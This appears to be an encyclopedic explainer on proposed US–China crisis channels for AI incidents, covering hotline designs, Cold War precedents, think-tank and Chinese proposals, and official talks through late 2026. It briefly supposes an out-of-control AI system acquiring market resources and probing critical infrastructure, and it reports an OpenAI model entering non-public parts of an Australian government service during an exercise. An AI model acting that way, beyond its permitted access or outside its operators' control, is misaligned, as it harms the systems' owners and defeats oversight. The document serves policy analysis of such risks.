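# AI hotlines and crisis channels between states: proposals, design and obstacles

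## What an AI crisis channel between states would be

An AI crisis channel is a standing link through which one government can quickly tell another about a dangerous event involving artificial intelligence (AI), ask what is happening, or say that something was not an attack. Most proposals concern the United States and China. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, gives an example. The US military intends to deploy thousands of autonomous systems, which can act without a person directing each move. If one malfunctioned in the South China Sea or lost contact with the rest of its swarm, the US military might want to tell the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, that the machine's actions were unintended.

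Chinese forces nearby would see what the machine did and would have to guess why. The newsletter aisafetychina reports a Chinese expert's warning that other governments could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a similar warning about AI-enabled cyber incidents. The problem does not require especially advanced AI, since a simple drone with a broken radio could cause it.

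### Four kinds of message

A call about the stray machine could carry several kinds of message. The simplest is a notification, a factual message that a defined event has happened or is under way. For example, the caller could report the machine's type, its last position and when it stopped responding. The PLA could check much of this against its own radar.

The receiving government could not verify the caller's most important claim, that the United States did not intend what its AI system did. Such a statement about intent is a reassurance. There is at least one reported precedent between the US and Chinese militaries, though it did not involve AI. Ruhl recounts that in 2020 US defence officials learned that the PLA feared a surprise American attack, and that General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of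 any attack. Reassurances are hard to trust because a government planning an attack would have every reason to send the same words. Their value depends on who gives them, whether the caller has told the truth before, and whether the system's behaviour is consistent with the caller's account.

The PLA might also call first, to ask whether a system belongs to the other side and whether that side can still control it. Such a question demands more of the link than a notification does, because the person who answers probably does not know and has to find out from a unit at sea or from the engineers who built the system. Asking also has a drawback for the caller, since it shows the other side what the caller has been able to observe.

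The remaining kind of message is a request to act together, which Ruhl illustrates with a different scenario. China learns that a highly advanced system trained by the leading civilian AI laboratory in a third country has begun to behave strangely. The system is accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. This would be a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' direction in a way they cannot readily stop. Neither the United States nor China caused the event, so neither has anything to explain or disown. They need to act together, and Ruhl supposes that they may have only minutes to do so. He leaves open what they would do.

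One conversation would probably mix these. The American officer with the stray machine might report the fault, deny any hostile intent, ask where the PLA last saw it and request that Chinese ships keep their distance. The distinction still affects design, because a duty officer with a form can send a notification at any hour, but a credible reassurance needs somebody who plausibly speaks for the government, and joint action needs somebody with the power to order it.

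### Hotlines, notification mechanisms, dialogues and contact lists

People use "hotline" loosely for almost any arrangement of this sort, but strictly it means a crisis channel for direct contact, by voice or text, between leaders, commanders or duty officers. Nearly everyone cites the direct link between Washington and Moscow as the model. The two governments agreed on it in 1963, after finding during the Cuban missile crisis that ordinary diplomatic messages travelled too slowly for the nuclear age. Leaders later used it in attempts to calm other crises, including the Six Day War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell modelled the US–China AI link she proposed in October 2026 on it.

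People often use the same name for three other arrangements, which differ from a hotline and from each other in who speaks, how fast, and whether anyone has to answer.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | How fast | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders, commanders or duty officers, directly | Minutes, at any hour | Somebody should be on duty, but nothing can force a government to reply |
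| Incident notification mechanism | A designated office on each side, usually in writing | Within whatever time the two sides have agreed | The side with the incident may have a duty to send; the other may owe no more than an acknowledgement |
| Standing dialogue | Delegations, at scheduled meetings | Weeks or months | Delegates reply across the table, unless one side cancels |
| List of contact points | Whoever the list names | As fast as that person picks up | No |

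The difference between a hotline and a notification mechanism has already caused some confusion. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), about the two countries' September 2026 agreement, compared the planned link to a nuclear hotline. Before the agreement, Washington had wanted a "notification mechanism" through which the two countries would warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). Such a mechanism could work without a president's involvement. It might also carry only notifications, in which case the PLA could learn of the stray machine but have no way to ask a follow-up question.

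A hotline has the opposite weakness: it can carry any message but does not oblige anyone to send one. Washington and Moscow addressed this in 1971 by adding a rule, the Accidents Measures Agreement. As Ruhl describes it, the agreement stressed the importance of communicating about nuclear weapons accidents over the hotline and also covered warnings of planned missile launches. A channel's trigger is the agreed description of an event that justifies or requires its use, and the event need not be an accident. Ruhl suggests that an AI version of the agreement could include advance notice of major training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) and of new AI-enabled military systems.

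A duty to send messages is easier to write into an agreement than a duty to answer them. Ruhl notes that the Chinese authorities have a history of ignoring crisis lines, including during the 2023 spy balloon incident. The table's last column therefore shows what the parties have promised, which may differ from what they would do in a crisis.

A standing dialogue is too slow for dealing with a stray machine, but officials can use it to agree on what the words in an urgent message mean. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents as separate parts of the September agreement. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and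 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A list of contact points is the most limited arrangement. It gives officials someone to call without setting any terms for the conversation, though a current telephone number for the right person may be very useful in an emergency.

### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

AI companies have had to sort out a similar confusion among themselves. The clearest attempt is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum argues that people treat sharing, reporting and response as interchangeable, and that mechanisms designed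 on that assumption are either too broad to act on or too narrow to allow real oversight.

The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Information flows in every direction, whether or not there has been an incident, and the exchange depends heavily on trust. In March 2025, for example, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

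Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It normally goes one way, from company to government, within a fixed period and under a legal duty. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering from it. The affected company's technical, legal and security teams usually lead this work, which happens in real time.

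Much of this carries over to states. A standing dialogue serves as information sharing, a notification mechanism serves as reporting, and a request to act together is part of response. But a company reports to an authority that can punish it for silence, and two governments have no authority above them. Each is both reporter and recipient, and the only sanction for keeping quiet is the other's anger when it finds out. The company scheme also has no obvious place for reassurance. Rival militaries would call each other mainly because one may suspect the other of an attack, whereas a regulator that receives an incident report does not usually suspect the company of having attacked it.

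Several of the Forum's practical warnings apply more strongly between states than between companies. The Forum warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines are set as though someone had already found the root cause. For the machine in the South China Sea, a state sending a useful first message would have to admit that it did not know the cause. The Forum also advises sharing near misses and minor anomalies voluntarily, so that they do not crowd out serious reports. And it warns against letting participation in a sharing forum accidentally trigger reporting duties, since people will then share less. A delegate who mentioned a flaw at a dialogue meeting and found that this had opened a formal incident would presumably be less willing to mention another.

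The Forum's most important caution is that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them. For example, an alert could reach a foreign ministry at night, when nobody there can interpret it or pass it to an engineer.

Companies' incident reports would also have to feed into notifications between states, because a government may not be the first to know. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) recounts that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. If the service had belonged to China rather than to an American ally, Washington could not have explained the intrusion until OpenAI reported it, and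 Beijing might well have noticed first.

### Confidence-building measures, Track I and Track II

Diplomats would class an AI crisis channel as a confidence-building measure, a step short of arms control that lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding. Such measures leave weapons in place but give each side more information about the other's conduct, or a faster way to ask about it. A favourite precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to Ruhl, the US National Security Commission on AI suggested an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on it, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, has pointed to it as a model for managing US–China competition.

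*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes such an autonomous incidents agreement as a possible forum for states to share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. It also counts the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy as a confidence-building measure. Sixty countries have endorsed this statement of norms, which helps define responsible behaviour in advance but does not give commanders a contact to call, as a crisis channel would.

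These measures appeal to governments that distrust each other because they require little of them. Ruhl argues that an AI hotline could improve safety without immediately touching on subjects such as American export controls on advanced chips. But measures that constrain governments so little have an effect only if people use them.

Governments discuss such measures in official talks, known as Track I. The American and Chinese governments held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led by officials from the White House's National Security Council, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Experts and former officials also hold unofficial talks, known as Track II, where they can try out ideas without committing anyone. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think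 tank, and Tsinghua University have led Track II talks on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a speaker named Edelman describes their setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

It is hard to establish how much Track II talks change what governments do. Founders Pledge, where Ruhl works, says it funded US–China AI dialogues that preceded the statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That timing is consistent with influence but does not prove it. Experts at a Track II meeting can draft a protocol for a crisis channel, but only governments can activate and staff one.

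### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to establish what the White House called a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. They have not published how the channel will work. In mid-November EconoTimes noted that public materials did not identify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks, but the Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention the channel.

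## The main US–China proposals and how they differ

The first proposals concerned autonomous military systems and took as their model the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, a set of rules for sailors, rather than a hotline. The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, suggested an autonomous incidents agreement, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, then worked it out in more detail. Ruhl, who recounts this history, discloses that the fund he manages paid for the CNAS work.

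### From ships at sea to training runs

In the years before 1972, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. The 1972 agreement required captains on both sides to keep well clear of the other navy's ships, signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby, and refrain from mock attacks such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing vessel. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés, and their officers met every year to review incidents. Most of this work took place before an incident or well after it.

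A version for autonomous systems would need some changes. An uncrewed boat can't use judgement as a captain can and responds to signals only as its designers provided for, so programmers as well as the fleet would need to know the rules on distance and signalling. Commanders would also need to know what the other side's machines do when they lose contact with their operators. This kind of agreement suits only systems that meet physically. Two navies can agree on how far apart their vessels should stay, but it is hard to see an equivalent rule for an AI agent that has entered a foreign computer network.

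By 2023 the discussion had extended to civilian AI. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop held that year by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing among the measures suited to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Private companies build most of these models, so the governments making an agreement would often not be the ones operating the systems, a difficulty the navies of 1972 did not have.

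Ruhl's June 2024 proposal covers both military and civilian AI. He proposes a hotline, which could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the lines the two governments already have. He also proposes an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, modeled on the 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement. He argues that prevention will sometimes fail, so governments also need a way to respond. He adds that measures tied to what AI can do today will be out of date within months. A hotline is less likely to go out of date, since nobody has to predict what the callers will need to discuss.

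Under the 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They would do the same if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. Each would also give notice before launching a missile beyond its own territory towards the other.

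The accident clauses carry over to AI fairly well. A government could promise to report an unexplained AI incident that might look like an attack, and the word "unexplained" would let it call before it knew the cause. Ruhl's suggestion of advance notice for major training runs is harder to put into practice, because a training run takes place inside a data centre and looks from outside much like any other heavy computing. A missile launch is a single event that the other side's sensors would probably detect anyway, so a government that did not announce it would soon face awkward questions.

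The US government could also hardly promise China reliable notice of large training runs now, because American companies no longer have to report those runs to it. When Ruhl wrote, an executive order required these reports, and he compared his proposed notice to it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Asia Society, a newer order from June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before its release.

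### A narrower, civilian channel

After the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed something more modest. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describe a lightweight but formal channel for notifying the other government of time-sensitive incidents. They present the design as provisional and draw on experience with nuclear weapons, cyber security and public health. It rests on seven principles:

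1. Only the United States and China take part, because they lead in frontier AI and because a small group costs less to coordinate.
2. The channel carries technical information about incidents and little else, and officials use it routinely between emergencies to keep it in working order.
3. Its use is voluntary. Neither government takes on enforceable commitments or gains an advantage over the other.
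4. It deals with risks that both governments face, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. Other mechanisms handle plainly hostile acts by a state.
5. Both governments recognise it formally, provide for its renewal and keep investing in it.
6. Civilian agencies run it.
7. The two governments can later widen its scope, deepen their coordination or admit other countries.

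Several of these principles respond to a worry in Washington that China will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both want it about equally, and they see some signs that both do. They point to the US administration's change of approach after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. They also cite China's 2025 national emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is decent evidence that both governments worry about AI, but weaker evidence that they worry about the same incidents or that either would want to tell the other about one.

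The fourth principle is the hardest to apply because officials would need to know whether an incident was hostile before deciding whether it belonged on the channel, and nobody may know that in the first hour. Elmgren and Koh also rule out using the channel for attribution, or arguing about who was responsible. A duty officer could get around the problem by reporting only what a system did and leaving the other side to judge. But a government that feared it was under attack would mostly want to hear about intent, and Ruhl had that kind of message in mind for the stray machine in the South China Sea.

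The proposals also differ on whether states would have a duty to send messages. Ruhl's model is an agreement that required certain messages, while Elmgren and Koh choose the word "notification" over the Frontier Model Forum's "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a regulator. A voluntary channel is easier to set up, but the other side could infer very little from silence. If Beijing heard nothing during a strange cyber incident, it could not tell whether Washington knew of no fault in an American system or had decided not to mention one. Elmgren and Koh propose a three-tier framework for when and how officials use the channel, but they do not specify the tiers, so it remains unclear how much pressure officials would be under to call.

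The same institute has also proposed a forum where officials could settle such details. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue. Officials would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents, and routinely exchange information about them and about their own domestic rules. They would also set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and afterwards consult and review what had happened.

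Only the notification procedures amount to a crisis channel, but the other functions would do much to make one usable. The reviews seem especially valuable because they would let each side check whether the other's earlier explanations were accurate. The annual meetings under the 1972 agreement gave American and Soviet naval officers a chance to do this.

Godek and Elmgren base their structure on a more recent precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which US and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the governments would introduce in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, industry representatives and cyber security specialists, and would cover both military and non-military matters. For military AI in the physical world, however,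 Godek and Elmgren would adapt existing defence channels, including the MMCA itself and the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two defence establishments. A call about a stray military machine would therefore go through a different channel from a call about an AI model loose on civilian networks.

Godek and Elmgren conclude from past dialogues that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The body they propose has a rather broad scope by that standard. It would handle definitions, domestic governance, notification and reviews, with industry taking part, so the two governments could disagree on many points. The phased start should help if officials agree on notification early, before they have settled every definition.

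### How much to agree in advance

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested a broader agreement, in which the official dialogue could set up a "crisis management mechanism" for defining red lines, or limits that neither side should cross. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and the use of AI by third parties and non-state actors. If officials have already agreed that a certain kind of incident is unacceptable, they need not argue about its seriousness while it is happening. But negotiating those limits could take far longer than setting up a hotline, and a government might delay the hotline until the negotiations succeeded.

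MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reject Triolo's suggestion as more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. They prefer regular contact between technical experts in the two governments, who would compare their methods for testing models and reducing risks without trading concessions. They borrow a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who describes "parallel" discussions and actions in which each country improves its own practice because it sees a reason to, whatever the other does.

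MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had its own reasons for following it. The example works better for restraint that a country would choose anyway than for a crisis channel, which is useless unless the other government also adopts it and has someone willing to read messages and reply.

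The two writers suggest that, even under this modest scheme, the parties might commit to contacting each other between scheduled meetings when something extraordinary happens. This would be a minimal crisis channel, with no dedicated office or agreed trigger. So their disagreement with Triolo is mostly about how much the governments should settle beforehand.

A small poll gives limited evidence of what experienced negotiators think is achievable. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, reports that a former US diplomat asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics for government talks by feasibility and value. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and six were participants in Track II work on AI safety. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI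 models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

The group was small and recruited through professional contacts and referrals, and its ratings are informed guesses. They still suggest that some subjects on Triolo's list are easier than others. Biosecurity controls and risks from non-state actors scored among the best when Kimmel combined feasibility with value. The former diplomat would start with a working group sharing information on one or two topics, in a way that requires little from either side, and then build technical cooperation.

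Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal is more ambitious, at least in the measures that would accompany the channel. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles for governing AI on 7 October 2026. According to IANS, she wants a secure line to Beijing, modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline, so that the two countries can communicate quickly about a major malfunction, a loss of control or another serious incident that threatens either country's security. Most of the framework concerns domestic regulation. Under the plan described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check the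 models covered by these standards before release.

Cantwell also calls for domestic reporting of serious failures, which would give Washington information to share through the channel. Elmgren and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start the channel anyway because mature reporting systems might take too long to develop. Their timing seems right, though an early channel would depend heavily on companies volunteering what they know.

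In September, Cantwell and 16 colleagues had already pressed Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. This is close to the kind of negotiation MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid. Cantwell's October framework also calls for closer coordination of export controls to keep the most advanced American technology from adversaries, and Beijing is unlikely to treat those controls as separate from talks on guardrails. The framework is still a policy proposal, and IANS notes that its recommendations would need further legislation or executive action to become binding.

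### Chinese experts' versions

Chinese specialists have also supported incident communication, usually as part of a wider argument about the terms of cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, collects several of their views from around the May summit. These are the views of scholars and think tanks, not official policy.

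Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, offers the most developed set of conditions. The first is reciprocity, with both countries exchanging safety-incident reports, methods for evaluating models and techniques for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined on its own.

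This affects the design of a notification form. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two sides could base a shared template on a reporting framework from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China), the AI Incident Database and a scheme from an American university centre. All three are sensible starting points, but a template built only from them might look to Cai like one more American framework. Chinese officials would presumably want to add their own categories. Even if reciprocity gives both sides the same duties, Washington may send most of the notifications if American companies run the most capable models.

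Cai's second condition is a limited scope. She would include cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control in autonomous systems, the protection of critical infrastructure and red lines for AI in nuclear command, along with mechanisms for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. This scope is much wider than that of the IAPS channel. She does not want AI security used as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

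MacCarthy and Schonander also want a narrow agenda, and they too want to keep the talks from becoming a way to limit Chinese AI. Many in Washington fear instead that China will use safety talks to win relief from export controls. Both camps can therefore agree to "narrow" talks for different reasons, and an incident at a cloud provider or with an open-source model would quickly test whether they meant the same thing by "narrow". Cai's third condition, openness, is that a few technological powers should not set the rules for AI alone.

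Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's CISS, comes closest to the IAPS designs. She calls a sweeping US–China framework unrealistic and favours cooperation in specific areas where the two countries' interests overlap. Her examples, as aisafetychina reports them, include a communication mechanism for AI incidents, talks on terminology and risk frameworks, technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and scenario exercises run jointly or in parallel. The exercises are a useful addition because officials are likely to discover during them, without much harm, that the two sides read the same phrase differently or that nobody knows whom to call next.

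Her colleague Sun Chenghao would extend the 2024 nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and deepen it between China and the United States with more detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants red lines that both sides can accept. His proposal also covers non-military risks, such as loss of control over AI agents. On the same evidence, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, supports cooperation in broader terms, arguing that only the two countries can bring others towards an effective framework.

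Chinese state media have also carried calls for an emergency line. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, quotes Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, who wants emergency communication channels for use after an AI-enabled attack on critical systems. Elmgren and Koh would handle some of these attacks elsewhere, since the attacker might be a state.

### What Track II participants recommended

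The most specific Chinese proposal for a hotline came out of the long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and CISS. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published recommendations on military AI. The recommendations are their own, not a position adopted by the whole group, though the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

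Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people have time to intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity on its own, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, a government could tell its rival that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

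He would combine the hotline with explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that protect critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries do not use the same term for very different degrees of machine autonomy.

Sisson recommends a rule of conduct rather than a communication channel. She argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. In Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance*, she divides a military crisis involving AI into initiation, action, effect and response. Her rule applies at initiation, while Jiang's hotline would mainly be used later, after one side has felt an effect and before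 it has responded.

The two ideas support each other to some extent. If both countries had accepted Sisson's rule, an attack that an AI system began without human authority would be either a malfunction or a violation. A government calling to report a malfunction could then point to a rule it had promised to follow, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it. Xiao Qian, responding to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, welcomes her proposed hierarchy of risks as a starting point for talks and says the two countries should define and mutually recognise security red lines.

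Jiang's version conflicts with the IAPS preference for civilian agencies. A military hotline reaches the people who might be about to retaliate, but Elmgren and Koh worry that military institutions are especially exposed to political disruption, so the line might be unavailable when needed. The better choice may depend on the incident. A civilian office is a plausible place to report a stolen model, but it is a slow way to reach a cyber commander who believes an attack has begun.

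Other unofficial contacts have produced less detailed advice on channels. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe their visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. Kelly presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for detecting early warning signs. The three came away convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they did not propose a design for an incident line. Kimmel reports that Concordia AI counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, so the Brookings–CISS recommendations are only a small part of the unofficial discussion.

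There may also be less independent agreement than the number of proposals suggests. Elmgren took part in the April visit and co-wrote both IAPS proposals, and Ruhl's fund supported the CNAS study. Such overlap is normal in a small field and does not make the ideas worse. But support from Cai, Xiao and Jiang is probably better evidence of independent agreement than another American paper would be, because they have different concerns.

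### The proposals and the September agreement

The table compares the main designs. "Not specified" means that the proposal, or the published account of it, leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Purpose | Civilian or military | Voluntary or binding | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement (National Security Commission on AI, CNAS) | Reduce risks from autonomous military systems | Military | An agreement between governments, on the 1972 pattern | Not specified |
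| Ruhl | Urgent calls about AI incidents, with advance notice of training runs and deployments | Both | Agreed notification clauses, on the 1971 pattern | A new line or existing hotlines |
| Elmgren and Koh | Prompt technical notification of incidents | Civilian agencies | Voluntary | State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; Chinese foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration of China, as one option |
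| Godek and Elmgren | Definitions, routine exchange, notification procedures and reviews | Both, with existing defence channels for physical military incidents | Not specified | A coordinating group under appointed representatives |
| Triolo | Crisis management around agreed red lines | Both | Agreed red lines; legal force not specified | Not specified |
| Cantwell | Rapid contact in a serious AI incident | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
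| Cai | Reciprocal incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning | Both | Reciprocal; legal force not specified | Not specified |
| Jiang | Prevent retaliation after an accidental or unauthorised AI operation | Military | A hotline alongside explicit red lines | The two militaries |

The September agreement most resembles the IAPS work. It pairs a dialogue with a separate incident channel, and Elmgren and Koh had suggested placing their channel within or alongside the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both the White House and the Chinese State Council describing the agreed channel as bilateral. In November Bessent said it would provide prompt notice of serious incidents involving each country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. His description sounds more like a notification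 system than a leaders' hotline. The planned exchange of testing practices is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommended for the dialogue.

The two governments appear to be handling military communication separately. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This separation resembles the one Godek and Elmgren proposed, but the short Chinese statement gave few details, and Wu does not report that the memorandum covers AI. Jiang's dedicated military line for AI incidents therefore has no clear counterpart in the reported agreements.

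The governments also have not announced red lines of the kind that Triolo and Jiang want, or advance notice of training runs. Bessent referred to each country's models, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover Ruhl's scenario of a runaway system from a third country. The published terms do not specify whether civilian agencies will run the channel or whether either government must use it, the points on which the proposals differ most.

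None of this establishes that any proposal influenced the agreement. Before the summit, economic officials from the two countries discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, but no published account traces those discussions to a particular paper. Governments that wanted to warn each other about AI incidents could have thought of a bilateral notification channel themselves. Cantwell's October framework could not have influenced the agreement, because it appeared twelve days after the White House announced the channel.

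## Official US–China AI talks from Woodside to Shenzhen

The September 2026 agreement followed nearly three years of official contact on AI. In that time, government delegations are publicly known to have met on the subject only twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Presidents held most of the other discussions at summits, where they also had to make time for trade, Taiwan and Iran.

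### Woodside, November 2023

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 at a country estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. They did not announce a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, which press reports had predicted. They left officials to settle the date, agenda and delegations, which took about five months. In April 2024 Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said during a visit to Beijing that the first talks would take place within weeks.

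Woodside's larger contribution to crisis communication was military. Beijing had suspended most senior military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At Woodside, Xi agreed to resume them, including the MMCA meetings on safety at sea and in the air and telephone calls between theatre commanders. The two governments kept these contacts separate from the planned AI talks. If an American autonomous vessel had strayed in the South China Sea in early 2024, the restored military links would have been the obvious way to explain the incident, but the two governments had not agreed to use them for that purpose.

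### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met for one day in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they were not seeking joint commitments and that US technology policy was not negotiable.

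The two governments then issued separate statements and no joint text. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive, and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments set no date for a second round.

Accounts differ on who attended. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, which would explain why the talks made little progress. Asia Society describes generalists on both sides, which would suggest that both governments, not only Beijing, need to send different people to the next round.

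Both accounts partly fit the known leaders of the delegations. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy full time, while Yang, the Chinese lead, was responsible for a region of the world and so was less specialised. But a White House official who knows export controls and semiconductor supply chains is still a generalist compared with an engineer who has tested a frontier model. Asia Society's description seems more accurate for the people who did most of the talking, and Brookings is probably right that the two sides were unevenly matched. Nothing in either account suggests that the delegations included people who would have to interpret an incident report during a crisis.

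The United States and China held no second round while Biden was in office. The Geneva talks therefore produced one exchange of views and some personal contacts, which lasted only as long as the officials stayed in their jobs.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already adopted the position on nuclear weapons in 2022, but China had not stated it publicly before.

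The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform that decision. If an AI-assisted warning system mistakenly reported incoming missiles and a commander who believed the report recommended a launch, humans would still have made every decision, so the launch would be consistent with the statement. The presidents also did not create a way for either government to ask whether the other was keeping its word.

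Even so, the Lima statement is the only result of the Biden-era talks that an official could use in a crisis. An official calling to deny that an AI system was about to launch a nuclear attack could point to a commitment both presidents made publicly. The other side might not believe the denial, but it would know which commitment the official meant.

### The gap after the change of administration

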